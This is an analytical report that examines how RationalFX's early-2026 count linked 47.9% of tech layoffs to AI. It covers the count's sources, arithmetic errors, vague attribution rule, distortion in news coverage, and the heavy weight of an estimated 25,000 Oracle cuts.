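# How RationalFX attributed nearly half of early-2026 tech layoffs to AI

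## What RationalFX published and how it was reported

In early April 2026 RationalFX, a website about personal finance and currency trading, published a count of 78,557 layoffs announced by technology companies worldwide since 1 January. It linked 37,638 of them, or 47.9%, to "AI implementation and workflow automation". The business magazine Nikkei Asia reported the numbers, and technology news sites took them from Nikkei. By 8 April, headlines blaming AI for almost half of the job losses had appeared.

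Technology companies had been cutting staff for years before that. TradingPlatforms, a website that made a similar count, put the losses since 2021 at over a million jobs and described them as a correction after heavy pandemic hiring, according to IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026). A company that cut staff in early 2026 could therefore have had several reasons, so somebody had to decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. Readers cannot tell what the 47.9% measures without knowing the attribution rule, the test used to make that decision.

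### The publisher

The RationalFX name first belonged to a currency broker. Paresh Davdra and Rajesh Agrawal started it in Brighton in 2005 to make international bank transfers cheaper, according to fDi Intelligence's *RationalFX stays on the money for foreign exchange*. Agrawal later became London's deputy mayor for business. City AM's *London forex firm founded by ex-Deputy Mayor Rajesh Agrawal shutters customer accounts* reported that customers of the broker, by then based in London's Docklands, could no longer withdraw their money. The broker entered special administration, an insolvency procedure for payment firms, on 29 November 2023, according to *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration*, a notice from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA. High Court judge Mellor (2025) recorded in *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re* that attempts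 at a solvent sale had failed and that the directors saw no option but to cease trading.

The RationalFX name stayed in use after the broker became insolvent. By early 2025 it was appearing on layoff counts, and Greenberg's *Tech Layoffs Show No Signs of Stopping* reported one of them as research by "the company". Journalists have since described that company in different ways. Sherman's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026* (2026) called it a "financial research firm", LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) a "foreign exchange comparison site", and TechTrends' *The tech companies with the most AI-driven layoffs in 2026* a "personal finance and trading education platform". Network World, quoted in Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*, called it a "U.K.-based financial services company", which fits the insolvent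 broker better. RationalFX's April release named an analyst, Alan Cohen, but no owner, so readers cannot tell from it who now owns the name or whether the broker's founders are involved.

The most likely reason for a trading site to count layoffs is publicity. RationalFX let journalists use its data and graphics for free if they credited it with a link. Links from news sites tend to raise a website's search ranking, and the visitors they bring can be worth money. FxScouts, a comparable site for beginner traders, explains that some brokers pay it a commission when a reader signs up through its links. RationalFX may or may not make money this way. It seems to send out its releases by email, since Africa Eye Report's *2025’s AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026), an article on the January release, still contains the words "I am sharing our report". None of this makes the numbers wrong,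 and more established compilers of layoff data also ask for links, but a publisher of this kind gains more from a striking percentage than from a cautious one.

### Four overlapping sources

ITEdgeNews, an African technology news site, published the text of the April release, in which RationalFX names US WARN notices, TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi as sources.

A WARN notice is the advance notice that larger US employers must file before a mass layoff under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. It records where and when the layoffs will happen and how many jobs they affect. For example, the Salesforce filing described in IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) covered 133 jobs in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue, effective 5 October. TrueUp is a technology job portal that also runs a layoff tracker, which compiles layoffs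 from news reports, companies and filings. RationalFX drew on the running round-ups of layoffs published by the news site TechCrunch.

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, created Layoffs.fyi, the best known of the layoff trackers. He enters a layoff only if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or someone has otherwise verified it, and he links each entry to its source. He leaves out rumours and warns that the totals are probably too low, since many layoffs never become public.

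These sources mostly describe the same events. Suppose a company announces 1,000 job cuts worldwide. TechCrunch reports the announcement, and Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp each enter 1,000 cuts, citing a news article. Two weeks later, the company files a WARN notice for 300 of those jobs in California. A compiler who mistakes the notice for a new round of cuts will count 1,300. To avoid this error, the compiler has to match entries by company and date, and decide whether each filing adds jobs or only gives the location of jobs already counted. The extra sources are still useful because filings can reveal cuts that the press missed.

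RationalFX did not explain in the release how it matched entries. Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce software, reported that Layoffs.fyi counted 71,447 layoffs in the first quarter. RationalFX's tally is 7,110 higher, or about 10%. RationalFX cannot have just added its sources together, because the total would have been several times larger. The difference could be layoffs that Layoffs.fyi missed, duplicates, or higher estimates for the same companies.

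### Checking the arithmetic

The tally is concentrated in a few companies. RationalFX's ten largest entries add up to 58,154 layoffs, or 74% of the total:

| Company | Home country in the release | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | United States | 25,254 |
| Amazon | United States | 16,000 |
| Block | United States | 4,000 |
| Meta | United States | 2,200 |
| WiseTech Global | Australia | 2,000 |
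| ams OSRAM | Austria | 2,000 |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 1,900 |
| ASML | Netherlands | 1,700 |
| Atlassian | Australia | 1,600 |
| CoverMyMeds | United States | 1,500 |

The arithmetic behind the AI share is correct, since 37,638 divided by 78,557 is 47.9%. RationalFX also attributed 59,510 layoffs to the United States and called that 76.7% of the total, but it is 75.8% of 78,557. The 76.7% figure was repeated around the world without correction. It fits a total of 77,557, which differs from the published total by one digit, so somebody may have mistyped a number. The country figures in the release do not show which total is right. They add up to 76,687, which leaves 1,870 layoffs, or 870 on the lower total, for countries that RationalFX did not list. The lower total would raise the AI share only to 48.5%.

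RationalFX wrote that job cuts were "concentrated in the United States", but it sorted layoffs by the company's home country, not by where the employees worked. Its ranking lists all 25,254 Oracle layoffs under the United States, although Salesforce Ben described Oracle's cuts as global. It also lists all 16,000 Amazon layoffs as American, although Amazon's restructuring affected hundreds of employees in India, according to Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans 4,000 Job Cuts as AI Slows IT Demand*.

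Earlier releases of the running count followed the same practice. In March, TechNode Global repeated RationalFX's figure of 1,700 cuts in Veldhoven, the Dutch town where the chip-equipment maker ASML has its headquarters, and Newswav's *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* attributed the losses in such places to the companies based there. The 59,510 are therefore layoffs by American companies. The number of people who lost jobs in the United States must be smaller, but the release doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

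RationalFX also projected 318,592 tech layoffs for the whole of 2026. It assumed that the daily pace of the first quarter would hold. January, February and March have 90 days, and

78,557 × 365 / 90 = 318,592.

The arithmetic is correct, but the method is weak because it assumes that layoffs will continue at the same rate every three months. Oracle and Amazon account for 41,254 layoffs, more than half of the tally. Without them, the same formula gives about 151,000, which is no better as a forecast but shows how much two companies affect the result. The March projection, which Newswav reported, had been 264,730.

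### What counts as an AI layoff

RationalFX wrote in the release that the 37,638 layoffs "have been attributed directly or indirectly to AI implementation and workflow automation". The release gave no rule for attributing layoffs to AI, but it referred readers to a full report for the "complete research methodology" and to a spreadsheet for the raw data, so a rule may still exist. The closest an earlier edition comes to a rule is a sentence that London Loves Tech reprinted in 2025, in which RationalFX introduced its AI figure with "We estimated" and described the layoffs as "directly related" to AI and automation tools. That wording implies that someone at RationalFX made a judgement, but does not explain the grounds for it. The April release broadened the description by adding "indirectly".

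The number of layoffs that count as AI layoffs depends on what it means to cut a job because of AI. In replacement, AI already does the work, as when a company dismisses customer service staff because a chatbot now answers customers' questions. In anticipation, managers cut the job now because they expect AI to do the work later. In funding, the company cuts the job to spend the salary money on AI, for instance on data centres, and the job may be one that no AI system can do.

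Layoffs in which AI replaced workers give some evidence of what the technology can do. Those made in anticipation of AI show what managers believe about it, and managers may be wrong and have to hire again. Layoffs made to fund AI reflect the cost of chips and buildings, and a company could make them even if its AI products never took over any of its own staff's tasks.

"Directly or indirectly" can cover jobs replaced by AI, jobs cut in anticipation of AI, and jobs cut to fund it, and RationalFX's own descriptions vary just as widely. It called Oracle's cuts, which make up more than two thirds of the AI count, "entirely AI-driven", but said they reflected a shift of resources "into automation and AI infrastructure", which reads most naturally as funding. For Block, Atlassian, WiseTech Global and Telstra, RationalFX described a move to "AI-assisted operations", which could mean replacement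 or anticipation. Its analyst, Cohen, said automated systems were in many cases "still far from ready to replace" human labour. If Cohen was right, replacement cannot explain much of the AI count.

TradingPlatforms used its AI label just as loosely, grouping cuts made to fund AI with cuts made in anticipation of what it would do. In the analysis that IANS reported, many of the cuts were early cost-cutting to pay for AI infrastructure. A research lead at the site told HR Dive that companies were reorganising "around the expectation that AI can take on an increasing share of work". A later TradingPlatforms edition, reported in Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs*, covers "artificial intelligence restructuring, automation or strategic AI pivots", and nearly every large technology company in 2026 has probably made a strategic AI pivot.

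AI washing means blaming AI for layoffs that a company makes entirely for other reasons, such as having hired too many people. These companies issue much the same statements as companies that have automated the work, so a count that includes every layoff where the company mentioned AI would include both.

### From the release to the headlines

Most readers learned of the figures through Nikkei Asia's article. Index.vn (2026), a site that summarised the article, kept the words "directly or indirectly", so Nikkei had probably kept them too. Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter, omitted those words from its one-sentence summary of the article: "nearly half were attributed to AI implementation and workflow automation". Reports further removed from the article changed the wording more.

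On 7 April, the Spanish-language site The Standard CIO (2026) published an article based on the release itself. The next day, Tom's Hardware published *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (Morales, 2026), which drew on Nikkei's article. Two other technology news sites, TweakTown and TechSpot, published similar pieces.

| Outlet | Source it credited | Its wording for the AI count | Oracle's layoffs |
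|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard CIO | RationalFX | attributed "directly or indirectly" (in Spanish) | 25,254, over two thirds of the AI count |
| Tom's Hardware | Nikkei Asia | "cut due to AI" | "more than 10,000" |
| TweakTown | Nikkei Asia, citing RationalFX | "directly linked" | "10,000 or so" |
| TechSpot | "reports" | "tied to automation and artificial intelligence" | "more than 10,000" |

TweakTown's phrase "directly linked" is close to the opposite of the release's wording. Tom's Hardware went further in the body of its article, attributing the cuts to "the reduced need for human workers". That explanation covers only the replacement of workers, but RationalFX described the largest company in the count as having moved its money elsewhere.

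The Oracle figures were also misleading. A reader who sees 10,000 Oracle layoffs beside an AI count of 37,638 will suppose that Oracle accounts for about a quarter of that count and that the rest is spread across the industry. RationalFX had warned that Oracle "heavily skewed" the figure. The Standard CIO repeated the warning, but the three English-language sites did not. The coverage distorted the American share as well. TweakTown wrote that 76.7% of the cuts "occurred in the United States", and Tom's Hardware wrote that more than 76% of the positions were "located in the U.S."

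The Standard CIO, in an otherwise careful account, reported that Oracle had internally justified all its cuts as a direct consequence of its turn to AI. That claim does not appear in the release.

### The doubts that travelled with the figure

Tom's Hardware and TechSpot included criticism of the share of layoffs attributed to AI. Both quoted Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI.

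Hodjat, an executive at Cognizant, had told Nikkei Asia of the job cuts, "I don't know if they are directly related to actual productivity gains." Hodjat added that AI sometimes "becomes the scapegoat from a financial perspective", for instance when a company has overhired, and expected real gains to take another six months to a year. If that timing was right, AI can have replaced few of the workers whose layoffs were announced by 1 April. Most of the layoffs attributed to AI must then have been made in anticipation of gains, to fund AI spending, or for other reasons that companies blamed on AI, a practice called AI washing. But Hodjat was giving an impression and cited no figures, and Cognizant sells the kind of help that companies need when AI does not yet work unaided.

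Hodjat also said that Cognizant did not expect to lay off staff. On 29 April, three weeks after the Tom's Hardware article, the company announced Project Leap, a programme to rebuild its operations around AI. CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs* reported that the money was for severance and other personnel costs, and cited an Indian news outlet's estimate of up to 15,000 job cuts. The later TradingPlatforms edition listed Cognizant with 15,000 AI-linked layoffs. Hodjat's forecast about Cognizant was wrong, but his remark about scapegoats may still be sound, and could now be applied to Cognizant too.

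Fortune (2026) reported that Altman, speaking at the India AI Impact Summit in February, said there was "some AI washing", in which companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and also "some real displacement by AI". He did not know the proportions. His remark supports the claim that AI washing exists, and it comes from someone who knows the industry and also sells AI to it. He was not commenting on RationalFX's figures, because they did not yet exist.

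RationalFX's own doubts received less coverage. Cohen wrote of "several converging trends being reported under the same headline", including the unwinding of pandemic hiring. RationalFX also wrote that unnamed analysts expected a large part of the AI-attributed layoffs to end in quiet rehiring, often abroad and at lower pay. Woollacott (2026), in *Replacing workers with AI?*, reported a related prediction that the research firm Gartner made in November. Gartner expected that by 2029 companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off because of AI, but it expected the rehiring to cost the companies far more.

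RationalFX's most pointed warning was about how companies explained their layoffs. Block, Atlassian, WiseTech Global and Telstra had all presented their cuts as part of a shift to AI, and RationalFX called this "a pattern that is becoming harder to take entirely at face value". It still included all four companies in its count of AI layoffs.

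## Which companies make up the 37,638

In its April release, RationalFX named only six companies whose layoffs it linked to AI: Oracle, Block, Atlassian, WiseTech Global, Telstra and Envato. It had named more in the previous dated release of its running count, on 9 March, which linked 9,238 of 45,363 layoffs (20.4%) to AI. Sherman reprinted the March list of the companies with the most AI-related cuts. RationalFX counts from 1 January each time, so the April totals should include the March ones. A reader can therefore rebuild most of the 37,638 by starting with the March list and adding the layoffs RationalFX attributed to AI in April.

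### Rebuilding the count

The eight companies on the March list account for 9,198 layoffs, which leaves 40 at companies RationalFX did not name. In April, RationalFX raised Oracle's figure from 254 to 25,254 and attributed all of those layoffs to AI. It also tied every Australian layoff in its data to AI, according to the release ITEdgeNews published. That adds Atlassian, Telstra and Envato to the list, which already included WiseTech Global.

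| Company | Layoffs | Running total | Basis for the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (payments) | 4,000 | 4,000 | March list |
| WiseTech Global (logistics software) | 2,000 | 6,000 | March list |
| Livspace (home design) | 1,000 | 7,000 | March list |
| eBay (online marketplace) | 800 | 7,800 | March list |
| Pinterest (social media) | 675 | 8,475 | March list |
| Angi Homeservices (home repairs) | 350 | 8,825 | March list |
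| Oracle (databases and cloud computing) | 254 | 9,079 | March list |
| MercadoLibre (online marketplace) | 119 | 9,198 | March list |
| Companies not named | 40 | 9,238 | Remainder of the March AI total |
| Oracle, further layoffs | 25,000 | 34,238 | April release |
| Atlassian (workplace software) | 1,600 | 35,838 | April release |
| Telstra (telecoms) | 650 | 36,488 | April release |
| Envato (online design marketplace) | 200 | 36,688 | April release |
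| Not identified | 950 | 37,638 | Remainder of the April AI count |

The table is a reconstruction that assumes RationalFX kept its March labels in April. The April release supports the label for Oracle, Block and the four Australian companies, which together had 33,704 layoffs, or 90% of the AI count. The other March entries, including the 40 unnamed layoffs, total 2,984. If RationalFX had dropped all of those labels, the unidentified part would grow from 950 to 3,934, still only about a tenth of the count.

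Meta probably accounts for much of the 950. TradingPlatforms, the website with the similar count, included 900 Meta layoffs in its AI list in mid-April, according to Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026). If RationalFX used the same number, 50 of the 950 remain.

Another combination fits nearly as well. RationalFX's total for Meta rose by 700 between March and April, and its total for Singapore rose by 180, apparently because of cuts at the crypto exchange Crypto.com. TradingPlatforms described those cuts as explicitly tied to AI. Together these increases account for 880, leaving 70 unexplained.

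Oracle's figure ends in 254 in both editions, so RationalFX seems to have added a round estimate of 25,000 to a number it already had. That one estimate makes up about two thirds of the AI count, so the count is less exact than it looks.

### One label for each announcement

RationalFX seems to attribute either all or none of the layoffs in an announcement to AI, without assessing individual jobs. Its AI figures for Block and WiseTech Global in March equal those companies' total layoffs, and in April it attributed all of Oracle's and Atlassian's cuts to AI. A job-by-job count would probably have given at least a few of these companies an AI figure below their total.

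The figures for 2025 suggest that RationalFX attributes layoffs to AI by announcement more than by company. In a February report, which African Eye Report's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026) reproduced, RationalFX put Amazon's 2025 layoffs at nearly 20,000 but linked only 14,000 of them to AI, the number that Amazon announced in October.

The February report also included a methodology, which was to add up the layoffs at each company and rank companies and countries by their totals. It described no step for deciding whether AI was the cause. That omission matters less than it would in April, because the February edition gave no AI total.

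Layoffs.fyi, by comparison, has a published attribution rule. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether to fund AI investment, replace people with AI or respond to disruption that AI had caused in the market. A company that cuts staff because its customers have switched to a chatbot would fall into the last category, even if it uses no AI itself. The rule is very broad and relies on what companies and journalists say, but readers can check whether somebody made the attribution for any entry, which they can't do with RationalFX's release.

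Labelling whole announcements can produce large errors in either direction. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs, 100 because software now does the work and 900 because it hired too many people. The company should add 100 to the AI count, but it adds 1,000 if RationalFX applies the label and nothing if RationalFX doesn't. Such errors might roughly cancel out across hundreds of companies of similar size, but there is no guarantee of that here, because Oracle accounts for 67% of the AI layoffs and the five largest entries account for 90%.

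The AI share therefore depends heavily on a couple of decisions. Keeping the total at 78,557 and changing one label at a time gives these results:

| Treatment | AI layoffs | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 37,638 | 47.9% |
| No Oracle layoffs labelled AI | 12,384 | 15.8% |
| Half of Oracle's layoffs labelled AI | 25,011 | 31.8% |
| Amazon's 16,000 layoffs labelled AI as well | 53,638 | 68.3% |

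RationalFX's country figures cover at least 77 companies: 54 American, seven Israeli, six Indian, four Australian and three from Singapore, plus ams OSRAM, ASML and Ericsson. The reconstruction names eleven companies with an AI label, about one in seven. The real number is higher, because the 990 layoffs without a company name must belong to others. Even so, "nearly half of tech layoffs" reflects the size of a few announcements much more than how common AI-related layoffs were among companies.

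### Why the share more than doubled in a month

Oracle accounts for nearly all of the increase in the AI share from 20.4% in the March edition to 47.9% in the April edition. Without Oracle in either edition, the share rises from 19.9% to 23.2%.

RationalFX added 33,194 layoffs to its tally between the two editions, 25,000 of them at Oracle. A small part of the rise in the AI count came from relabeling layoffs that were already in the tally. Newswav reported that the March total included Telstra's 650 cuts. That is too many to fit within the 40 AI layoffs with no company named, so RationalFX must have relabeled Telstra's cuts as AI layoffs afterwards.

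African Eye Report recorded an AI-related share of 28.5% for the whole of 2025, or 69,840 of 244,851 layoffs. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) gave a similar share as of that autumn, 27.3%, or 50,184 of about 184,000 layoffs, in what appears to be an earlier edition of the same count. The share was therefore a little over a quarter in 2025, fell to a fifth by March 2026 and rose to almost half in April.

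We can learn little about AI from either the drop in March or the jump in April. Amazon topped RationalFX's AI list for 2025 with 14,000 layoffs, but RationalFX left the 16,000 that Amazon announced in 2026 off the March list. Including them would have raised the March share to 55.6%, and the series would have risen steeply instead of falling.

The 2025 figure also depended on RationalFX leaving some big companies out of its AI count. By October, Intel had cut 33,900 jobs and Microsoft 19,215, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Neither is among the ten companies with the most AI layoffs that year, the last of which is Autodesk with 1,350, so RationalFX must have attributed few or none of their cuts to AI. That was reasonable for Intel, which said it needed to reduce costs after years of technical and financial trouble. But counting Intel's cuts as AI layoffs would have put the AI share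 for 2025 at 42.4%.

RationalFX may also have changed its attribution rule between editions. It described the 2025 layoffs as due to "company restructuring and the expanding use of AI" and the March ones as linked to AI and "organisational restructuring". In April it switched to "directly or indirectly". Almost any large layoff is an organisational restructuring, so the first two descriptions, taken literally, could cover nearly all of them. RationalFX clearly used a narrower rule, since it left most layoffs out, but the wording doesn't show what that rule was or whether it changed.

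### The matching count from TradingPlatforms

TradingPlatforms published almost the same result in early April. It linked 38,088 of 80,117 layoffs to AI, or 47.5%, according to the release on IT Edge News (2026). Its AI count was 450 higher than RationalFX's, and its total was 1,560 higher. HR Dive (2026) described TradingPlatforms as a "U.K. broker connection firm", so it is in much the same business as RationalFX. It also used similar sources: TrueUp, TechCrunch and WARN notices.

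Both publishers also gave Oracle 25,254 layoffs, Australia 4,450, Sweden 1,938 and Singapore 1,196, although their figures for India and Israel differ. Their wording is similar too. In February RationalFX wrote of "a structural shift in how technology companies operate" after several years of post-pandemic correction. In April TradingPlatforms wrote of "a deeper transformation in how technology companies operate" after several years of post-pandemic adjustment.

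No link between the two publishers is documented, but their figures and wording match and they share sources, so TradingPlatforms is a poor independent check on RationalFX. A mistake in a tracker that both used would appear in both counts.

TradingPlatforms is useful for another reason, which is that its later editions show how such a count develops:

| TradingPlatforms edition (2026) | AI layoffs | All layoffs | AI share |
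|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | 38,088 | 80,117 | 47.5% |
| Mid-April | 39,088 | 84,223 | 46.4% |
| Late April | 47,088 | 93,038 | 50.6% |
| July | 90,065 | 160,377 | 56.2% |
| August | 91,215 | 163,427 | 55.8% |

The increase of exactly 1,000 in mid-April matches the layoffs at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The next increase, of exactly 8,000, matches a single announcement by Meta. African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026) described those layoffs as part of a restructuring to improve efficiency and invest in AI infrastructure. Attributing them to AI took the AI share past half.

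By July the AI count had almost doubled. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) listed 17,094 AI-related layoffs at Amazon and 15,000 at Cognizant, which together make up about three quarters of the increase since late April. Cognizant's were new, but most of Amazon's dated from January. TradingPlatforms cannot have labelled those as AI in late April, because its AI count then, minus Oracle and Meta, was only 12,934, fewer than Amazon's 16,600. Without Amazon, the July share would have been 45.5%, slightly lower than in early April, so the apparent steady rise in AI layoffs over the spring and summer comes largely from reclassifying Amazon's layoffs.

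Some of the figures in these editions are impossible. In mid-April TradingPlatforms attributed 65,357 "AI-related" layoffs to the United States, far more than its AI count for the whole world. That was probably the US total for all layoffs, mislabeled as AI-related. The Story Thailand's *Tech layoffs top 84,000 amid global AI shift* (2026) omits the figure and explains the contradiction.

The July edition has a similar but less obvious problem. TradingPlatforms gave the United States 51,076 AI-related layoffs, but the same edition listed 53,248 at Oracle, Amazon and Meta alone. Compare the Cloud repeated the American figure alongside the company figures without comment. Oracle's figure also rose from 25,254 in June to 25,754 in July, and was back at 25,254 in August, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026).

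TradingPlatforms described its August figure more weakly, saying that AI had been "cited as a factor" in 91,215 layoffs, as IT Edge News (2026) reported. A factor can be minor, and a company can cite AI without having automated anything. TradingPlatforms analyst Stanislava Savisheva had said in July that AI had become "the default explanation for workforce reductions" and that many of the year's layoffs were strategic business decisions rather than a direct result of AI replacing people. If she is right, the 56.2% in the same edition mostly measures how companies explained their layoffs.

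Savisheva also suggested in August that companies might choose that explanation because investors now treat mass layoffs as a sign of discipline if the company presents them as a move towards AI. Cisco's shares had risen 17% after it announced nearly 4,000 cuts, ServiceNow's about 9% over the following week and Monday.com's 2.3%. If she is right, companies gain by mentioning AI whatever their real reasons, and a count based on their statements could keep rising even if AI replaced nobody. Three share prices are weak evidence, though. ServiceNow had just reported 24% revenue growth, and Monday.com had raised its profit-margin forecast along with the layoffs, so investors had other reasons to buy.

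## Oracle: 25,254 cuts, all labelled AI

Oracle accounts for 25,254 of the 37,638 layoffs in the AI count, or 67%, and almost all of them come from one round of dismissals. On 31 March 2026, employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received dismissal emails from "Oracle Leadership" at about 6 a.m. local time, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026). Their managers had not warned them, and Oracle cut off their access to company systems immediately. RationalFX's tally ends one day later, on 1 April.

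### Where the 25,000 came from

The 25,000 cuts that RationalFX added to Oracle's earlier 254 probably came from the investment bank TD Cowen, which had estimated that Oracle would cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. The midpoint of that range is 25,000. This is an inference, because RationalFX did not explain the figure in its release, but Oracle had published no number that RationalFX could have used. RationalFX may have copied 25,000 from a news report, but the reporter would probably have taken it from the same estimate.

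TD Cowen's estimate was a forecast made well before the layoffs, not a count of people laid off. Capacity's *Could Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund AI data centre growth?* (2026) reported on 2 February that the bank expected up to 30,000 cuts, and a trade-press article reposted on longform.social (2026) dates the warning to January. In mid-March BenefitsPRO (2026), a news site about employee benefits, gave the full range and said Oracle was still evaluating the cuts.

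That distinction was easy to miss by the end of March. On the day of the layoffs, The Next Web wrote that TD Cowen "estimates the cuts will affect 18%" of the workforce, as though the bank had just assessed them. The percentage also fits only the top of the range, since Oracle's last published headcount was 162,000 and 18% of that is about 29,000. Cutting 25,000 jobs would be 15%.

Oracle did not confirm a number at the time. BenefitsPRO reported that Oracle's executives neither confirmed nor denied layoffs on their March earnings call, and the company declined to comment when the layoffs came, according to The Decoder's *Oracle reportedly lays off thousands of employees*. MarketWatch could not establish whether all 30,000 reported cuts had happened that Tuesday or whether more would follow later in the year. If the bank's range covered the whole year, RationalFX counted some layoffs before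 they happened.

Some outlets reported much lower figures. Business Today's *Today is your last working day* (2026) reported that around 12,000 employees were believed to have lost their jobs, with more cuts expected in the following weeks. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) reported more than 10,000 layoffs "in recent months". Neither outlet had a number from Oracle, so these figures are no more certain than TD Cowen's estimate, but using either would have given RationalFX a much smaller AI count.

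No better count had replaced the estimate by the summer. Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) reports that TradingPlatforms put Oracle's cuts at 25,754 for the first half of the year, including about 600 recent cuts in Romania. TradingPlatforms seems to have added this small, documented round to the same 25,000.

### Why Oracle cut the jobs

RationalFX called the Oracle layoffs "entirely AI-driven", but Oracle did not tell the employees that. It emailed them that it was eliminating their roles after considering its "current business needs", as part of a "broader organizational change". FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* quoted the same wording from copies that Business Insider had reviewed. The explanation is too vague to fit replacement, anticipation or funding. Companies word such emails cautiously, so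 the lack of any mention of AI is weak evidence that AI played no part. It does mean that Oracle was not using AI as an excuse when it dismissed people.

TD Cowen attributed the cuts to Oracle's need to fund its AI data centres. Oracle had a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply computing power to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. TD Cowen estimated that Oracle would have to spend $156 billion on the data centres and equipment, including about three million GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Capacity reported that American banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked projects and that the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen. Cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash.

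Oracle's later accounts support the claim that it was short of cash. Its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2026), shows that in the fiscal year to May 2026 its operations brought in $32.0 billion and it spent $55.7 billion on equipment and buildings. Oracle had to fund the $23.7 billion shortfall by borrowing, issuing shares or selling assets. TD Cowen's $8 billion to $10 billion would cover less than half of it.

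The bank's figure also looks high. Saving $8 billion by cutting 20,000 jobs works out to $400,000 per job, and saving $10 billion by cutting 30,000 works out to about $333,000. That is a lot for one year's pay at a company with about two thirds of its staff outside the United States. The estimate might cover several years, but Capacity gave no period.

Some commentators thought Oracle's profits made the layoffs hard to justify. RationalFX's analyst, Cohen, noted in the release published as ITEdgeNews' *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026) that the layoffs followed a 95% jump in net income. Net income rose to $6.13 billion in the quarter that ended in November 2025, but a one-off gain of $2.7 billion on Oracle's stake in the chip designer Ampere probably explains much of the increase. In the next quarter, net income was $3.7 billion. While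 Oracle is building this fast, it can also report rising profits and still need to borrow, because it pays for servers when it buys them but spreads their cost over about six years in its accounts.

Oracle did not accept that its AI contracts were such a strain. In its results of 10 March, Oracle (2026) wrote that it did not expect to raise extra money for most of the large AI contracts it had signed that quarter, because customers would pay in advance or supply their own chips. It had also raised $30 billion within days of going to investors in February. So Oracle could still borrow and did not have to cut jobs to keep building. But borrowing had become more expensive, and that alone can lead a company to look for savings.

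Bloomberg had reported a different motive for some of the cuts. On 5 March its unnamed sources described plans for thousands of layoffs across several divisions, and Bloomberg (2026) reported that Oracle was targeting roles it expected to need less in future because of AI. The same article also described the layoffs as part of a wider effort by technology companies to offset the cost of AI.

The best evidence for replacement also comes from Oracle's results of 10 March, three weeks before the layoffs. Oracle wrote that AI models for writing code had become so efficient that it was reorganising its product development teams into smaller groups. It added that the technology was "enabling us to build more software in less time with fewer people". By Oracle's account, AI was already doing at least part of the work.

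Oracle had a commercial reason to say so. Investors feared that start-ups using AI to write code would take customers from established sellers of business software, a prospect nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse". CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) quoted co-chief executive Mike Sicilia as answering that AI coding tools would be a threat if Oracle were not adopting them. A company that argues this will want to show that the tools work. Oracle's claim may still be true, but it concerned only the people who develop its products.

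Oracle's headcount by department gives a rough test of how much that claim could explain. CRN reported the percentage of staff in each of the main departments in May 2025, and the annual report lists the numbers for May 2026:

| Department | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 |
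| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 |
| Hardware and administration | 15,000 | 13,000 | −2,000 |
| Whole company | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 |

The 2025 department figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. Research and development accounts for a third of the fall, so even if AI coding tools had eliminated all 7,000 of those jobs, the other two thirds would need another explanation. Sales and marketing shrank by about 19%, compared with 14% for research and development. AI may have taken over some sales and support work too, but Oracle's claim in March did not cover that work.

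The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) describes one case of outright replacement, in which automated systems supervised by three senior architects reportedly took over the work of 47 database administrators in Austin. The Next Web took the case from a Time article and could not verify it from Oracle's disclosures. Even if the report is accurate, those 47 jobs are about 0.2% of the 25,254 cuts that RationalFX attributed to AI.

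TradingPlatforms, which used the same 25,254 figure, gave two conflicting explanations for the layoffs, and a reader could cite either as the reason for the AI label. In the Oman Observer article on its data, it attributed the layoffs to Oracle's need for money and denied that AI was directly replacing workers at scale. The article later describes automation as "replacing a wide range of administrative, support, and technical functions" at Oracle.

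Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, raised a possible explanation unrelated to AI, which is that Oracle was returning to a normal size after buying Cerner, a maker of electronic health records. Oracle had 136,000 employees in 2019, before the pandemic hiring boom, and 162,000 in May 2025. That increase of 26,000 is close to the number of layoffs RationalFX counted, and Oracle had reversed about four fifths of it by May 2026.

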